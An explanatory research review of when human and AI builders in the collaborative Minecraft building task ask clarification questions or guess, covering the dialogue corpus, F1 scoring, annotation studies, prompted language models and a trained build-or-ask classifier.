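# Clarifying Questions and Guessed Intent in Collaborative Minecraft Building

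## The building task and the builder's three options

Collaborative building in Minecraft is an experimental task in which two players assemble a structure of coloured blocks, but only one of them knows what it should look like. Minecraft is a video game in which players place and remove cube-shaped blocks. The player who knows the structure writes instructions, and the other player, who may be a person or a program, builds it. Researchers use the task to study how a person and a computer program can work together through ordinary language, partly because a game world costs much less to run than a physical robot. People write instructions quickly and leave things out, so the builder often has to choose between doing what the words say, asking what they mean, and working out what the writer probably wants.

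### The rules of the game

Narayan-Chen, Jayannavar and Hockenmaier (2019), in *Collaborative Dialogue in Minecraft*, defined the game and recorded 509 rounds of it between human players, called the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus. One player, the architect, has one window showing the building area and another showing the target structure, the arrangement of blocks that the pair has to produce. The other player, the builder, sees the building area but not the target structure, and is the only one who can place and remove blocks. The architect can walk around the area and watch every move, but is invisible to the builder. The two communicate by typed chat, and either can write at any moment.

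The building area is 11 by 11 cells on the ground and nine cells high, usually written 11 × 9 × 11, which makes 1,089 cells. The builder starts with 120 blocks, twenty each in red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple. A block can go into any empty cell that is on the ground or touches another block. There is no gravity, so if the builder removes a supporting block, the blocks it supported stay in the air. In the corpus, 53.6% of the target structures contain floating blocks.

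Each cell has coordinates inside the software, but the players never see them (Jayannavar, Ren and colleagues, 2025, *BAP v2*). The architect therefore can't identify a cell by number and has to write things like "one right from the last thing you built", where right means the builder's right. Instructions depend heavily on the builder's viewpoint and on the world state (the blocks standing in the area at that moment).

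The pair succeeds when the finished structure matches the target and lies entirely inside the building area. The structure can stand anywhere on the ground and face any of four directions, because the rules ignore horizontal shifts and rotations about the vertical axis. This affects which instructions count as unclear. On an empty board, the builder can follow "place a red block on the ground" without being told a position, because every position is correct. Once a few blocks are in place, each new block has to be positioned correctly relative to the others.

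### One instruction, three responses

In an invented round, the builder has put up a blue tower of four blocks and then, on the architect's instruction, a row of three red blocks along the ground from the tower's left side. The architect now types "put a row of three next to the tower". This specifies the shape, the number of blocks and that the row goes beside the tower, but not the row's colour, which free side of the tower it starts from, or whether it runs away from the tower or past it.

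The builder can follow the instruction literally and fill each gap with a default, a fixed rule that ignores the game so far. For example, the default might be blue when the architect names no colour, and towards the builder when the architect names no direction. The builder then places three blue blocks in front of the tower, which satisfies the instruction as worded. If the target structure has a blue row there, the architect has nothing to correct. Otherwise, the architect has to notice the error, type the colour and the side, and wait while the builder removes three blocks and places three others.

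A default works better when architects have habits. *Build What I Mean* is a benchmark that applies a fixed penalty for each question, and *2.5-D Decomposition for LLM-Based Spatial Construction* (2026) describes a program written for it. When an instruction in that benchmark lacked a number, the most common answer was three blocks, in 53% of cases. A rule that copied the height of a neighbouring stack or fell back on three was still wrong about 35% of the time. The instructions are short and tightly controlled, and nothing suggests that these rates would hold in free chat.

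A builder that copies the neighbouring stack already uses the world state instead of a fixed default. A builder that guesses from context uses everything it can see. In the invented round, the last row was red and stood on the left, so a red row on the right would make the structure symmetrical. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) describes the expectation behind the choice of colour, which is that a new part has the same colour and size as the part built just before unless the speaker says otherwise. When the guess is right, the architect gets the intended row after typing nine words and has nothing more to read or write.

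When the guess is wrong, and the right-hand row should be yellow, the architect types "yellow, not red" and waits through six moves. Bila and colleagues cite a case from the corpus in which an architect asked for one more block on a finished row without naming a colour. The builder reused the last colour, and the architect's next message overruled it. Only the colour the builder had inferred was wrong, and everything the architect had said was still true. Bila and colleagues use this difference to separate literal content from inference, since a listener can drop the inferred colour and keep trusting the stated number.

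A wrong guess about three blocks is easy to fix, but the repair takes more work the larger the guess is and the later the architect steps in. Narayan-Chen and colleagues saw builders misplace a whole sequence of blocks after an educated guess. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (Madge, Purver and Poesio, 2025) describes a game in which the architect asked for "the same thing on the other side". The builder went ahead without asking which way to mirror the blocks, and an extensive revision followed.

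The remaining option is to ask, "What colour, and which side?" The architect reads the question, types "yellow, on the right", and waits a little longer for the row, but the builder places three blocks and removes none. Asking can also go wrong. The architect may think the answer was obvious, and so have read and typed for nothing. The builder may ask only about the colour and still have to guess the side. The answer may also be unclear, since "on the right" depends on where a player stands. Madge and colleagues quote a builder who had to follow up with "forward to my right or in front of me?"

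### What can be wrong with an instruction

The instruction about the row next to the tower is underspecified, meaning that it leaves out something the builder needs. In *IDAT*, Mohanty, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2024) collected instructions for the IGLU competitions, which used a similar game, and asked people to mark those too unclear to carry out. Most of the resulting questions concerned colour, direction, the number of blocks, or which existing blocks to change. Questions about colour, direction and number arise when the instruction simply omits that information. For example, "Built yellow blocks across the north", an instruction listed in *Transforming Human-Centered AI Collaboration* (2023), drew the question "How many yellow blocks should be built?"

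Questions about which blocks to change usually arise from a different problem, referential ambiguity, where the architect's words fit more than one thing. "Destroy 2 purple blocks" is ambiguous if there are more than two purple blocks. So is "on top of the red end", from a game in Madge and colleagues' sample, if the builder can read either end of the row as the red one. An ambiguous phrase usually leaves two or three candidates, so the builder can name them and let the architect pick, whereas a missing colour leaves up to six possibilities and an open question is more natural.

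One instruction can have both faults. Jayannavar and colleagues give the example of an architect who asks for "a rectangle to the right of that" without giving the rectangle's size, colour, orientation or distance from "that".

A builder can also get a clear instruction wrong, by misreading it or by putting a block one cell too far along. The architect sees the same result, a row in the wrong place, but a question about meaning would not have prevented it. Jayannavar and colleagues had people review 1,616 test items, each containing a stretch of building by a human player and the conversation before it. They discarded 418 items, about a quarter, because it was unclear what the builder should do next; in some of these, the builder moved blocks without any new instruction. They discarded another 43 because the human builder had made an error that they could not repair from the following moves,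 and they corrected 149 more.

That left 1,155 items with clear instructions and correct builds. Their best program had an F1 score (explained below) of 53.0 out of 100 on these items, so its moves differed a good deal from the correct ones even when there was nothing to ask about. An experiment that counts only wrong builds cannot distinguish this kind of failure from a bad guess about an unclear instruction.

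People also disagree about which instructions are clear and which call for a question. Mohanty and colleagues had three annotators re-examine 100 randomly chosen instructions. The annotators' agreement was only "fair" on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement expected by chance.

### Questions before building and questions after

*Learning to Execute Actions or Ask Clarification Questions* (Shi, Feng and Lipani, 2022) sorts every builder message in the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus into eight types. Clarification questions ask about the meaning of an instruction, such as "What color?" or "Is it flat?", or about the whole task, such as "What are we building?" Verification questions ask for feedback on what the builder has already done, such as "Is this the cross you wanted?" Madge and colleagues call these confirmation questions.

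A clarification question delays the first block but can prevent a wrong one. A verification question comes after the blocks are placed, so it can only limit the damage by letting the architect object before the builder adds the next part to a faulty base. If the build is right, the architect only has to say "yes". Verification therefore suits guessing, where a builder tries something and then writes "like that?" Madge and colleagues read many such messages as a polite signal that the builder considers the instruction done and is ready for the next one or for a correction.

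Researchers define clarification questions differently. Narayan-Chen and colleagues list "did I clean it up correctly?" as one, though it comes after the work and asks for a check. Under the definitions of Shi and colleagues, it would be a verification question, so counts of clarification questions from different papers may not be directly comparable.

### Precision, recall and F1

A pair either completes the target structure or does not, but most experiments also want to credit a build that is nearly right. They count a block as correct if it has the right colour and sits in the right cell. Precision is the number of correct blocks divided by the number of blocks the builder has standing. Recall is the number of correct blocks divided by the number the target structure requires. F1 combines the two:

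F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 (many papers multiply it by 100) and is high only when precision and recall are both high. A builder that fills the area with blocks gains recall but loses precision, while one that places a single safe block gains precision but loses recall.

In the invented round, the target structure has ten blocks: the blue tower of four, the red row of three on the left and a yellow row of three on the right. The seven blue and red blocks are already in place. The architect has now said clearly that the new row is yellow and extends from the right side. The builder puts two yellow blocks in the correct cells, stacks a third on top of the second by mistake, and adds a stray fourth. Nine of the eleven blocks now standing are correct, so precision is 9/11, or 0.82, recall is 9/10, or 0.90, and block F1 is 0.86.

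The same formula gives a different score when applied to actions (single placements and removals), with a human builder's moves as the reference. Suppose the human placed the three yellow blocks. Two of the program's four placements match, so precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.57. The table compares the two scores for several things the builder might do in that turn.

| Builder's turn | F1 over blocks, against the target structure | F1 over actions, against the human's moves |
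|---|---|---|
| Places the three yellow blocks correctly | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Places two correctly and two wrongly | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Guesses the colour and places three red blocks on the right | 0.70 | 0 |
| Places nothing and asks a question | 0.82 | 0 |

F1 over blocks includes the seven blocks from earlier turns, so it stays fairly high whatever happens in this turn. It is higher for the builder that only asks than for the one that guesses wrongly. F1 over actions covers only this turn and is zero for both. Once the architect has answered the question or ordered the red row replaced, either builder can finish with a block F1 of 1.00. A score taken at the end of the game does not measure how much the architect had to read, type and wait.

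Jayannavar and colleagues score a program by comparing its actions with a human builder's. They first cancel any block placed and removed within the same stretch, so temporary supports don't affect the score. Where the instruction was unclear, the human may have guessed, and a program that guessed differently would lose points. That is a good reason to discard the 418 unclear items. The human's choice of position on an empty board is also arbitrary, so for those items the researchers shift and rotate the program's structure to best fit the human's before counting matches.

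In *IGLU 2022*, the organisers Kiseleva, Skrynnik and colleagues (2022) score each attempt by comparing the blocks in the building zone at the end with the target structure, so the order and number of moves do not matter. To calculate the training reward, they also slide the built structure over the target and use the alignment with the largest overlap.

A single F1 score does not show which part of an instruction the builder got wrong, so Jayannavar and colleagues also compute one score for action type and colour alone and another for location alone. The builder that laid a red row where a yellow one belonged would get 0 for colour and 1 for location. Their early neural-network builder was instead weaker on location, scoring 27.7 out of 100 on the cleaned test items, compared with 62.4 for colour.

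## Human builders and language models facing the same unclear instructions

The Minecraft Dialogue Corpus records how human builders handled unclear instructions. Later teams labelled each message in these games. With those labels, a researcher can stop a recorded game at an unclear instruction, give a language model the conversation so far, and compare its reply with what the human builder did next.

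### Forty volunteers and 509 games

Narayan-Chen and colleagues recruited 40 undergraduate and graduate students with varying Minecraft experience. Over three weeks, the volunteers came in pairs for 90-minute sessions. Each pair played a short warm-up round and then built as many structures as it could in the time left. Volunteers could return, but nobody saw the same target structure twice, and the researchers tried to give returning players a new partner and equal time in both roles. The software saved the chat, the blocks and the builder's position whenever a player sent a message or the builder moved a block.

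The 150 target structures ranged from 6 to 68 blocks, with an average of 23.5, and at least three pairs attempted each one. In an average game of 8.55 minutes, the architect sent 22.5 messages, while the builder sent 8.2 and made 49.5 block movements. The architect's messages averaged 7.9 words and the builder's 2.9 (counting punctuation marks as words), so the architect typed roughly 178 words a game and the builder about 24. A message or block movement came every six or seven seconds on average, so a builder who waited for an answer held up a fairly quick game.

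The average target had 23.5 blocks, but the average game had more than twice as many block movements. Building without waste takes one placement per block, so the other 26 movements correspond to about 13 blocks that the builder placed and then removed. Some of these were temporary supports for floating blocks, some were misclicks, and some were mistakes, but the averages don't show how many there were of each.

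Narayan-Chen and colleagues describe how such mistakes arose. Architects often wrote instructions that seemed sufficient to them but confused the builder, who then hesitated or sent a puzzled reply. Other builders carried on with a misreading or an educated guess, and could misplace a series of blocks before the architect stepped in. In the paper's example, the misplaced blocks form a yellow 6. Some builders said they were guessing ("I think I know what you want. Let me try") and kept building without further instruction. The researchers don't report how often guesses were wrong.

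Three people who had played the game labelled 100 messages by human architects, and a message could have more than one label. They judged that 47 gave an instruction, 23 corrected or clarified something, 17 confirmed what the builder was doing, and 12 answered a question. Architects sent an average of 22.5 messages a game, so this small sample suggests about five corrections or clarifications and fewer than three answers per game. Architects also corrected their own slips, so only some of the five were responses to wrong guesses by the builder.

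The researchers gave the players instructions that matter for the comparison with language models. They asked architects not to overwhelm the builder and to leave time for a response. They asked builders to follow the architect's instructions as faithfully as possible, and both players to write naturally and avoid idle chat. In their published account, they mention no instruction to builders about when to ask a question.

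### What the builders typed

Shi and colleagues gave exactly one label to each builder message in the corpus, 4,904 messages by their count.

| Label | Example | Messages | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of understanding | "Knew what you meant" | 1,296 | 26.43% |
| Verification question | "Like that or othwr way?" | 1,021 | 20.82% |
| Instruction-level question | "What color?" | 914 | 18.64% |
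| Greeting | "Ready?" | 808 | 16.48% |
| Other | "I got my first job from Minecraft." | 453 | 9.24% |
| Task-level question | "What's next?" | 252 | 5.14% |
| Status update | "I don't have enough green to continue." | 101 | 2.06% |
| Suggestion | "In the future we can call these donuts or something" | 59 | 1.2% |

At 8.2 builder messages a game, 509 games would produce about 4,200 messages, which is fewer than the reported total. Shi and colleagues do not explain the difference, so the shares are safer to rely on than the totals.

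Nearly 45% of builders' messages were questions. Clarification questions, asked beforehand, include both instruction-level and task-level questions and made up 23.78% of messages, slightly more than verification questions, asked afterwards. But a builder who asks a task-level question such as "What's next?" has usually finished the last instruction and isn't confused by it. Without the task-level questions, verification questions slightly outnumber clarification questions, 1,021 to 914. Many verification questions are also polite signals that the builder is ready to go on, as the previous section described, so neither count measures doubt accurately.

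Labels on messages also miss every builder who guessed and typed nothing. Counts of what builders did each time they had to act are more useful here. Shi and colleagues list 6,656 points at which the human builder built and 751 at which the builder asked a clarification question, about nine to one. Most of those 6,656 instructions were probably clear enough. The test portion of the corpus contains 1,616 of the building points, the same number that Jayannavar and colleagues had people review. The reviewers could not tell what the builder should do next at 418 of them. In the same portion, builders asked a clarification question at 163 points. People therefore seem to have built when the instructions were unclear at least twice as often as they asked, though the 418 include some cases where the builder moved blocks without any new instruction.

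Acting on an incomplete instruction is less risky for a human builder because the architect is watching. Jayannavar and colleagues note that architects often typed while the builder was placing blocks, with remarks such as "so it will look like a v". A builder who started on a partial instruction could receive the rest a few seconds later. A wrongly placed block could also prompt the architect to supply the missing details, as a question would.

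### Tracing what a question is about

Shi and colleagues' labels mark which messages are questions but not which instruction prompted each one. Kate Thompson, Julie Hunter and Nicholas Asher added that information in 2024 in the Minecraft Structured Dialogue Corpus (MSDC), using Segmented Discourse Representation Theory, a linguistic theory of how the parts of a conversation connect. *Japanese Discourse Structure Analysis Based on Segmented Discourse Representation Theory Using LLMs* (2026) explains that both chat messages and the builder's actions, such as placing blocks, count as units. Annotators link each unit to earlier ones and name the relation, such as Elaboration, Correction or Narration (*Nebula*, 2024). Under this scheme, a builder's "what color?" would link back to the instruction it queries, and an architect's "no, red" would have a Correction link to the blocks just placed.

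MSDC covers 547 dialogues rather than 509. It contains 960 clarification questions and 999 verification questions, which it calls confirmation questions, or about 1.8 of each per game. Shi and colleagues also found a nearly even split, though they used different definitions and a different count of messages.

*MDC-R* (Madge, Camilleri and colleagues, 2025) is a separate annotation of what the players' words refer to. Two professional linguists marked the referring phrases, such as "the 7", "the middle" or "that one", in 100 randomly chosen dialogues. Before each message, they could see an image of the scene from the builder's side. The software gave every block a short label such as a0 or a1, and the linguists entered the labels of the blocks each phrase referred to, so "the tower" could stand for a set of eight blocks. They marked 149 phrases as ambiguous.

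This kind of judgement is hard to make consistently. In a trial, two experienced annotators labelled the same five dialogues, which contained about 400 phrases, and reached a kappa of 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers expect the true figure to be higher because many of the disagreements were about slightly different sets of blocks. Still, another pair of linguists might well have marked different phrases as ambiguous.

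Madge and colleagues, in their paper on clarification requests, merged the two annotations for those 100 dialogues. A script matched them word by word, so that a researcher could see whether an ambiguous phrase sat near a question. The merged games contain 182 clarification questions and 218 confirmation questions. Of the dialogues, 77% have at least one clarification question and 75% have at least one confirmation question. (The paper gives these as 3.1% and 3.7% of all messages. Against the 3,343 messages listed for the same dialogues, they would be 5.4% and 6.5%.)

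Madge and colleagues selected the 40 ambiguous phrases for which the linguists had recorded two or more possible referents. Of these, 24 referred to something in the conversation and 16 to something in the building area.

### What people did with ambiguous phrases

Madge and colleagues found that only one of the 24 conversational phrases was even close to the subject of a later clarification question. No builder asked at the time what any of the 16 phrases referring to blocks meant. The researchers conclude that people in these games prefer to act on a presumed meaning.

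Many of these phrases needed no action. The paper gives a long list of architects' approving remarks, such as "that's perfect" and "oh that is magnificent builder". "That" could mean the last block, the last row or the whole structure, but the builder has no reason to ask which. Another common pattern is the builder's own "like this?" after finishing a step. "That", "this" and "it" account for 18 of the 24 conversational phrases. Probably only a fraction of the 40 ambiguities mattered for the next block, and only those support the finding that people didn't ask.

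In the wider corpus, some builders did ask about a referent. In one game the architect wrote "if you walk to the right side of the yellow triangle", the builder asked "my right?", and the architect apologised and changed it to the builder's left. In another, the architect used "the green block" for a pillar of eight green blocks. The builder at first took "the 8th block on top of the green block" to mean the one at the top of the pillar, and then asked. Examples like these may be missing from the 40 because, where architect and builder understood a phrase differently, the linguists recorded only the meaning the speaker intended. A phrase that puzzled the builder could therefore end up with a single referent and be left out of the comparison, which includes only phrases that looked ambiguous to the annotator, whether or not they did to the player.

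Human builders who asked for clarification typically asked about a property the instruction left out. When an architect asked for two orange blocks to the right of the last one, the builder replied "how should they be oriented". When another asked for "one orange below that one", the builder asked "diagonally or nah?" After an instruction to add blocks on either side of a yellow one, "making a t", the builder asked "what color blocks ?" In each case, several different builds were consistent with the instruction, and nothing in view showed which one the architect meant.

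People also asked a kind of question that Madge and colleagues did not see from any language model. Builders who had spotted a pattern interrupted the architect's instructions to ask "both sides or just this one?" or "Are we repeating the pattern with orange and yellow?" If the guess is right, the architect can answer "yes" instead of giving several more instructions.

### Two guesses and their repairs

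Madge and colleagues give two examples of games in which the builder acted on an ambiguous phrase and then had to redo the work. In one, the architect wrote "then place one on each side of the previous one", which could mean the block the builder had just placed or an earlier one. The builder chose one and started building. The architect replied "not the one you just placed", and the builder moved the blocks and asked "like that?" Given the same conversation, a language model asked whether the blocks belonged on each side of a particular green block or near a stack in the centre.

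Suppose the builder had already placed both blocks when the correction arrived. The guess then led to two wrong placements, two removals and two new placements, whereas a question would have led to only the last two. The architect would have typed about as much either way, since "not the one you just placed" is about as long as an answer to the model's question. The architect did lose some time waiting and had to make the effort to notice the error. If the guess had been right, the architect would have typed nothing. Guessing was reasonable with two candidates and two blocks at stake, even though the guess was wrong.

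A wrong reading mattered more in the other game, described in the previous section, where the builder had to revise "the same thing on the other side". The architect's correction, "that but on the other side", added almost nothing to the original wording. "The same thing" can mean either a copy or a mirror image. An L-shape copied to the other side of a tower keeps pointing the same way, while a mirrored one points the opposite way. Because the builder had to reproduce a whole substructure, a wrong reading affected many blocks. A short question ("copied or flipped?") would probably have been worth asking.

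The language model instead asked whether the architect meant mirroring the blocks "with respect to the y-z plane at x=0". Human architects in this game never see coordinates, so a player would have had to work out where that plane was before answering. Nobody answered the model's question in either game, so the model never got to build using an answer.

The two examples also show that the guesses rarely caused visible trouble. Madge and colleagues examined 40 ambiguous phrases, and they mention in their conclusion one case where the uncertainty caused problems later. They suggest that the ambiguity was mostly deliberate, to keep messages short, and that asking about it may not help much.

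### Four language models at the same points

For the comparison, Madge and colleagues took four kinds of moment from the 100 games: the subjects of clarification questions, the subjects of confirmation questions, and the two groups of ambiguous phrases. At each moment they gave a language model the conversation so far and the world state as a list of coordinates and colours, with no images. They used three models from Meta: Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model, a rough measure of its size), Llama 3.2 with 3 billion and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion. They also used an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which its developer trained to reason at length before answering.

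They also ran Llama 2 with two kinds of chain-of-thought prompt, which imitate such reasoning. One added "Think step by step". The other added a worked example in which the architect asks for a row of three blue blocks and then for a red block on top of "the blue block". In the example reply, the builder works through the problem in words, notices that there are three blue blocks, and asks which one.

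The researchers counted questions in all the replies. For the 16 phrases that pointed to blocks, one person also judged whether the reply contained a question about the ambiguous phrase.

| Builder | Questions in all replies | Relevant questions on the 16 phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Human player | not counted this way | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 276 | 0 |
| Llama 2 13B, "Think step by step" | 303 | 1 |
| Llama 2 13B, worked example | 327 | 3 |
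| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 354 | 3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 278 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 383 | 5 |

According to the paper's abstract, people ask about the task but hardly ever about references, and models do the reverse. The zeros in the human row support the claim about people, but the claim about models has weaker support. Even the best model asked a relevant question about only five of the 16 phrases, and at least one model asked none. The paper doesn't count questions about missing properties by type, and its printed examples show models asking about colour and position much as people did. It also gives no coefficient for the "low correlation" between humans and models that the abstract reports.

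Madge and colleagues read the rising counts as a sign that reasoning models are better able to ask questions. Llama 2's count did rise from 276 to 327 with the worked example and to 303 with the "Think step by step" line. But they group the Llama 3 models with the reasoning models, although Meta released them as ordinary instruction-following models, and the smallest of them asked about as often as plain Llama 2. The largest model asked the most questions, so size is an equally good explanation. The worked example also includes the kind of question that qualifies as relevant in the test, so the rise from no relevant questions to three may reflect imitation as much as reasoning.

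The paper also omits the total number of replies. The four kinds of moment add up to 440. If each drew one reply with at most one question, the models asked questions at between 63% and 87% of them. At that rate, a model would sometimes ask about the ambiguous phrase without having singled it out.

### An order to ask

The prompt may explain the high counts. The builder's instructions included the sentence, "You MUST include a question if the instruction is potentially unclear or ambiguous". They also required a reply with four fields: blocks to add, blocks to remove, a confidence value and a question. A model could fill in the blocks and the question together, so asking did not delay any building, and no architect had to read the question. The human builders had no such instruction or question field, and they were typing to a waiting stranger in a game that moved every few seconds.

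Some of the resulting questions were poor. For the instruction about two orange blocks, the human asked how the new blocks should be oriented, while the model asked how the existing blocks were oriented, which it could have worked out from the coordinates in its prompt. For "on top of the red end", Llama 3.3 asked which end was meant and offered two sets of coordinates. Madge and colleagues count that question as relevant, and it does address the ambiguity, but a human architect who sees no coordinates could not have answered it as written. The single judge was checking whether a question addressed the phrase, and had no reason to check whether a player could answer it.

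Madge and colleagues acknowledge two of the study's limits. They did not measure whether asking for clarification would have helped the rest of the conversation, and the text-only setting gave the models no viewpoint, so they could not interpret some instructions about left and right. The July 2025 preprint concluded that "humans" do not commonly ask for clarification when language is ambiguous, but the version published in November limits this claim to the participants in these conversations.

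Language models can ask far fewer questions when the prompt merely permits them. In *MLLMs Construction Company*, Sarzotti, Duca and colleagues (2025) had two copies of Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model, play architect and builder on 20 target structures from the corpus. They ran each structure three times, giving the architect the target as a list of coordinates, as pictures, or as both. The builder's prompt included instructions to give feedback, ask clarification questions when necessary, and report any assumptions. Across the 60 games, the builder asked 15 clarification and verification questions, or 0.25 a game, and only five of the 15 were direct questions. Human builders asked about 3.6 a game on the MSDC counts.

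The builder had plenty of reason to ask questions. The only structure the pair completed in each condition was an L of three blocks, and the average block F1 was between 0.22 and 0.30. The builder may have asked so little partly because the architect tended to write long lists of instructions. When the architect had the coordinates, it often dictated the structure block by block, which left little to ask about. The builder asked two questions when the architect had only coordinates, five when it had only pictures, and eight when it had both. Even so, this builder asked about once every four games, while another language model doing roughly the same job asked at most of its turns. The wording of the request is one of the main differences between them.

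Prompts can also discourage questions. *MineCEraft* (2026), which tests language models as construction engineers in Minecraft, tells the builder "Do NOT ask any questions" and requires it to start building immediately from wherever it stands. A low number of questions there would not show how well the model recognises gaps in its instructions.

### Newer models

The four models were small or dated even when the paper appeared, so the counts are weak evidence about current systems. Work from 2026 puts newer models in related building games, but the rules change how useful it is to ask a question. In *CRAFT* (2026), language models act as directors who describe a structure to a builder, and on each turn the builder either moves one block or asks for clarification. Asking uses up a turn, which is closer to the human game than a field where the model can ask without using one. But the builder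 chooses from a list of moves the software has already checked against the target, so it can make progress without fully understanding the directions. *Flout at Your Own Risk* (2026) uses the same simulator and keeps the option to ask without moving a block. Neither setup places a model at the exact moments where human builders in the Minecraft corpus guessed or asked.

There is evidence from outside Minecraft that newer models ask more clarifying questions. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scores chat assistants on whether they ask such questions, and the average across the models tested was 24.2%. The newest models at the time (GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4.1) scored between 62.2% and 81.4%, while 12 older ones scored under 10%. A current model would therefore probably ask more than Llama 2 under the same prompt, though its questions would not necessarily be better. One older model, Claude 3.5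 Sonnet, scored 66.9%, but its score dropped with almost any addition to the user's query, even a limit on the length of the answer. Madge and colleagues' prompt adds much more than that, with its coordinate system, compulsory format and order to ask.

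## A builder trained to choose between building and asking

The language models in the previous section asked questions because a prompt told them to. Earlier researchers had instead tried to train a builder on the recorded games, so that it would build and ask at the same points as the human builders. They started with a program that could only build.

### The 2020 builder

Jayannavar, Narayan-Chen and Hockenmaier (2020), in *Learning to execute instructions in a Minecraft dialogue*, split the Minecraft Dialogue Corpus at every point where the human builder placed or removed blocks. They used 3,709 of these points for training, 1,331 for choosing between versions of the program and 1,616 for testing. No target structure in the test appeared in training. At each point the program received the game so far and had to produce the human's next moves. It had 7,623 possible moves, since a builder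 can place a block of any of six colours in each of the 1,089 cells or remove the block there.

The program is a neural network that reads the conversation and the grid, picks a move, updates the grid and picks again until it chooses a "stop" action. The simplest version had an F1 over actions of 11.8 out of 100. Performance improved when the researchers added more of the game history, the latest moves and the builder's viewpoint, and enlarged the training data with reworded, recoloured and rotated copies of the games. The best version reached 21.2, but it still stopped early, after an average of 2.66 moves compared with 4.3 for human builders.

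The test itself accounts for some of the low score. "Place a red block on the ground next to the blue block" has four equally correct cells, but the program gets credit only for the one the human chose. The reference sequence is also incomplete when the human builder stops to ask a question. In one game the architect wanted a diagonal staircase of four steps, and the builder placed one red block and asked "diagonal staircase with this orientation?" A program that built all four steps would lose points for three of them. Jayannavar and colleagues therefore treat the score as a lower bound on what the program can do.

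The builder did not decide when to speak, a problem the researchers left for future work, but the component that decides when to stop came close to doing so. It takes the scores for possible block moves as input, because the researchers expected stopping to be more likely when the next block was unclear. An unsure builder could therefore stop with a row unfinished, but it could not tell the architect what was missing.

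### What the 2022 builder reads and chooses

Shi and colleagues added the missing option of asking a question. Using their labels for the builders' messages, they supplemented the building points with 751 points where the human asked a clarification question and 1,470 where the human typed something else, such as a greeting, an "ok" or "like this?" Their program has to choose whether to build, ask a question or say something else, and when it builds, it also has to pick the blocks.

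In the invented round from the start of this report, the blue tower and the red row on its left are standing, and the architect has just typed "put a row of three next to the tower". The program receives up to 100 words of the conversation, about half of an average game's, with "architect" or "builder" in front of each message. It also receives the grid, where each cell is either empty or holds one of the six colours. The cells of the last five moves are numbered from 1 to 5. If the builder put up the tower from the bottom and then the row, the top two blue blocks have 1 and 2, and the red blocks have 3, 4 and 5. The program receives the type, colour and position of the last move separately. The 2020 builder also received the player's position, but Shi and colleagues list no such input, so their program has to interpret "on the right" without information about which way the builder faced.

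The network turns every word and every cell into a list of numbers, then combines these lists through a mechanism called attention. For each word, it scores how well that word matches every other word, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the other words' numbers. It does the same among the cells, leaving out those where no block could go because they touch neither the ground nor another block. In between, it passes information between the text and the grid, so the word "tower" and the cells that hold the blue blocks can draw on each other. The scores don't show whether the trained network actually links them this way.

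After several rounds of this, the network chooses a location, a colour and a type of action separately. It scores each of the 1,089 cells as the place for the next move. It also averages the numbers for all the words and uses the result to score the six colours and the possible types of action. Separating the choices makes learning easier than in the 2020 design, which had to learn "red in this cell" and "yellow in this cell" as unrelated moves.

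Training rewards the network for giving a high probability to whatever the human did. If the human in the invented round had asked about the colour, the right answer at that point would be "ask", and the network's choices of cell and colour would not count. The network computes the action type separately from the colour and position, and the design doesn't use uncertainty about the colour to decide whether to ask. It could therefore give all six colours equal probability and still choose to build. It has to learn from examples when people ask. A later section covers builders that use their own uncertainty. When the network chooses to ask, it outputs only the label "ask", and Shi and colleagues left the wording of the question to future work.

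### Building alone

Shi and colleagues first trained their program only to build, and retrained the 2020 builder under the same conditions for comparison. They turned words into numbers with either GloVe, a fixed list that gives each word the same numbers everywhere, or BERT, a Google language model whose numbers for a word depend on the sentence around it. The table shows F1 over actions on the 1,616 test points.

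| Training examples | 2020 builder, retrained | 2022 builder with GloVe | 2022 builder with BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,709 | 16.1 | 35.0 | 34.5 |
| 5,563 | 18.7 | 36.5 | 30.1 |
| 9,272 | 18.4 | 37.8 | 30.4 |
| 12,981 | 18.2 | 39.4 | 35.4 |

The new design roughly doubled the score at every training size. BERT did no better than the simpler word list, and Shi and colleagues suspect that its larger network was harder to train on so few examples. Even the best version got many builds wrong. It chose the right colour about 60% of the time, and when an architect asked for a 3 × 3 square, it built only parts of one.

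These scores also overstate the builder's skill, because the researchers supplied the human's true earlier moves before each prediction. Suppose the human in the invented round placed a yellow row on the right, and the program starts with a blue block in front of the tower. It loses credit for that block, but its next prediction starts with the human's yellow block already in place, so it only has to continue the row. In a real game, the blue block would still be there. Supplying the true moves also hides much of the harm from guessing, since one correct block reveals the colour and side that the architect left out.

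Jayannavar and colleagues note in *BAP v2* that Shi and colleagues' program predicts single actions while their own predicts whole sequences, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. The 35.0 to 39.4 range can be compared with the retrained 2020 builder in the same table, but not with the 21.2 that the original builder reached unaided.

### Build, ask or say something else

For the second experiment, Shi and colleagues trained the program only to choose a response, not to place blocks. The test had 2,145 decision points: 1,616 where the human built, 163 where the human asked a clarification question and 366 where the human typed something else. These counts are converted from the percentages they reported.

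| What the human did | Program builds | Program asks | Program says something else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built | 1,516 | 70 | 30 | 1,616 |
| Asked a clarification question | 36 | 104 | 23 | 163 |
| Said something else | 131 | 135 | 100 | 366 |
| Total | 1,683 | 309 | 153 | 2,145 |

Shi and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 80.05% (the counts give 80.2%), but a program that always builds would be right at 1,616 of the 2,145 points, or 75%. Almost all the correct answers come from the building points. On the 529 points where the human typed something, Shi and colleagues' program matched the kind of message only 38.6% of the time.

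The program asked a question at 104 of the 163 points where a human had asked one, a recall of 64%. At 36 of the 163 (22%), it would have started building instead. It asked 309 times in all, so about one in three of its questions (34%) came where a human had also asked. This is well above chance, since people asked at only 7.6% of all points. But an architect working with this builder would get nearly twice as many questions as one working with a person.

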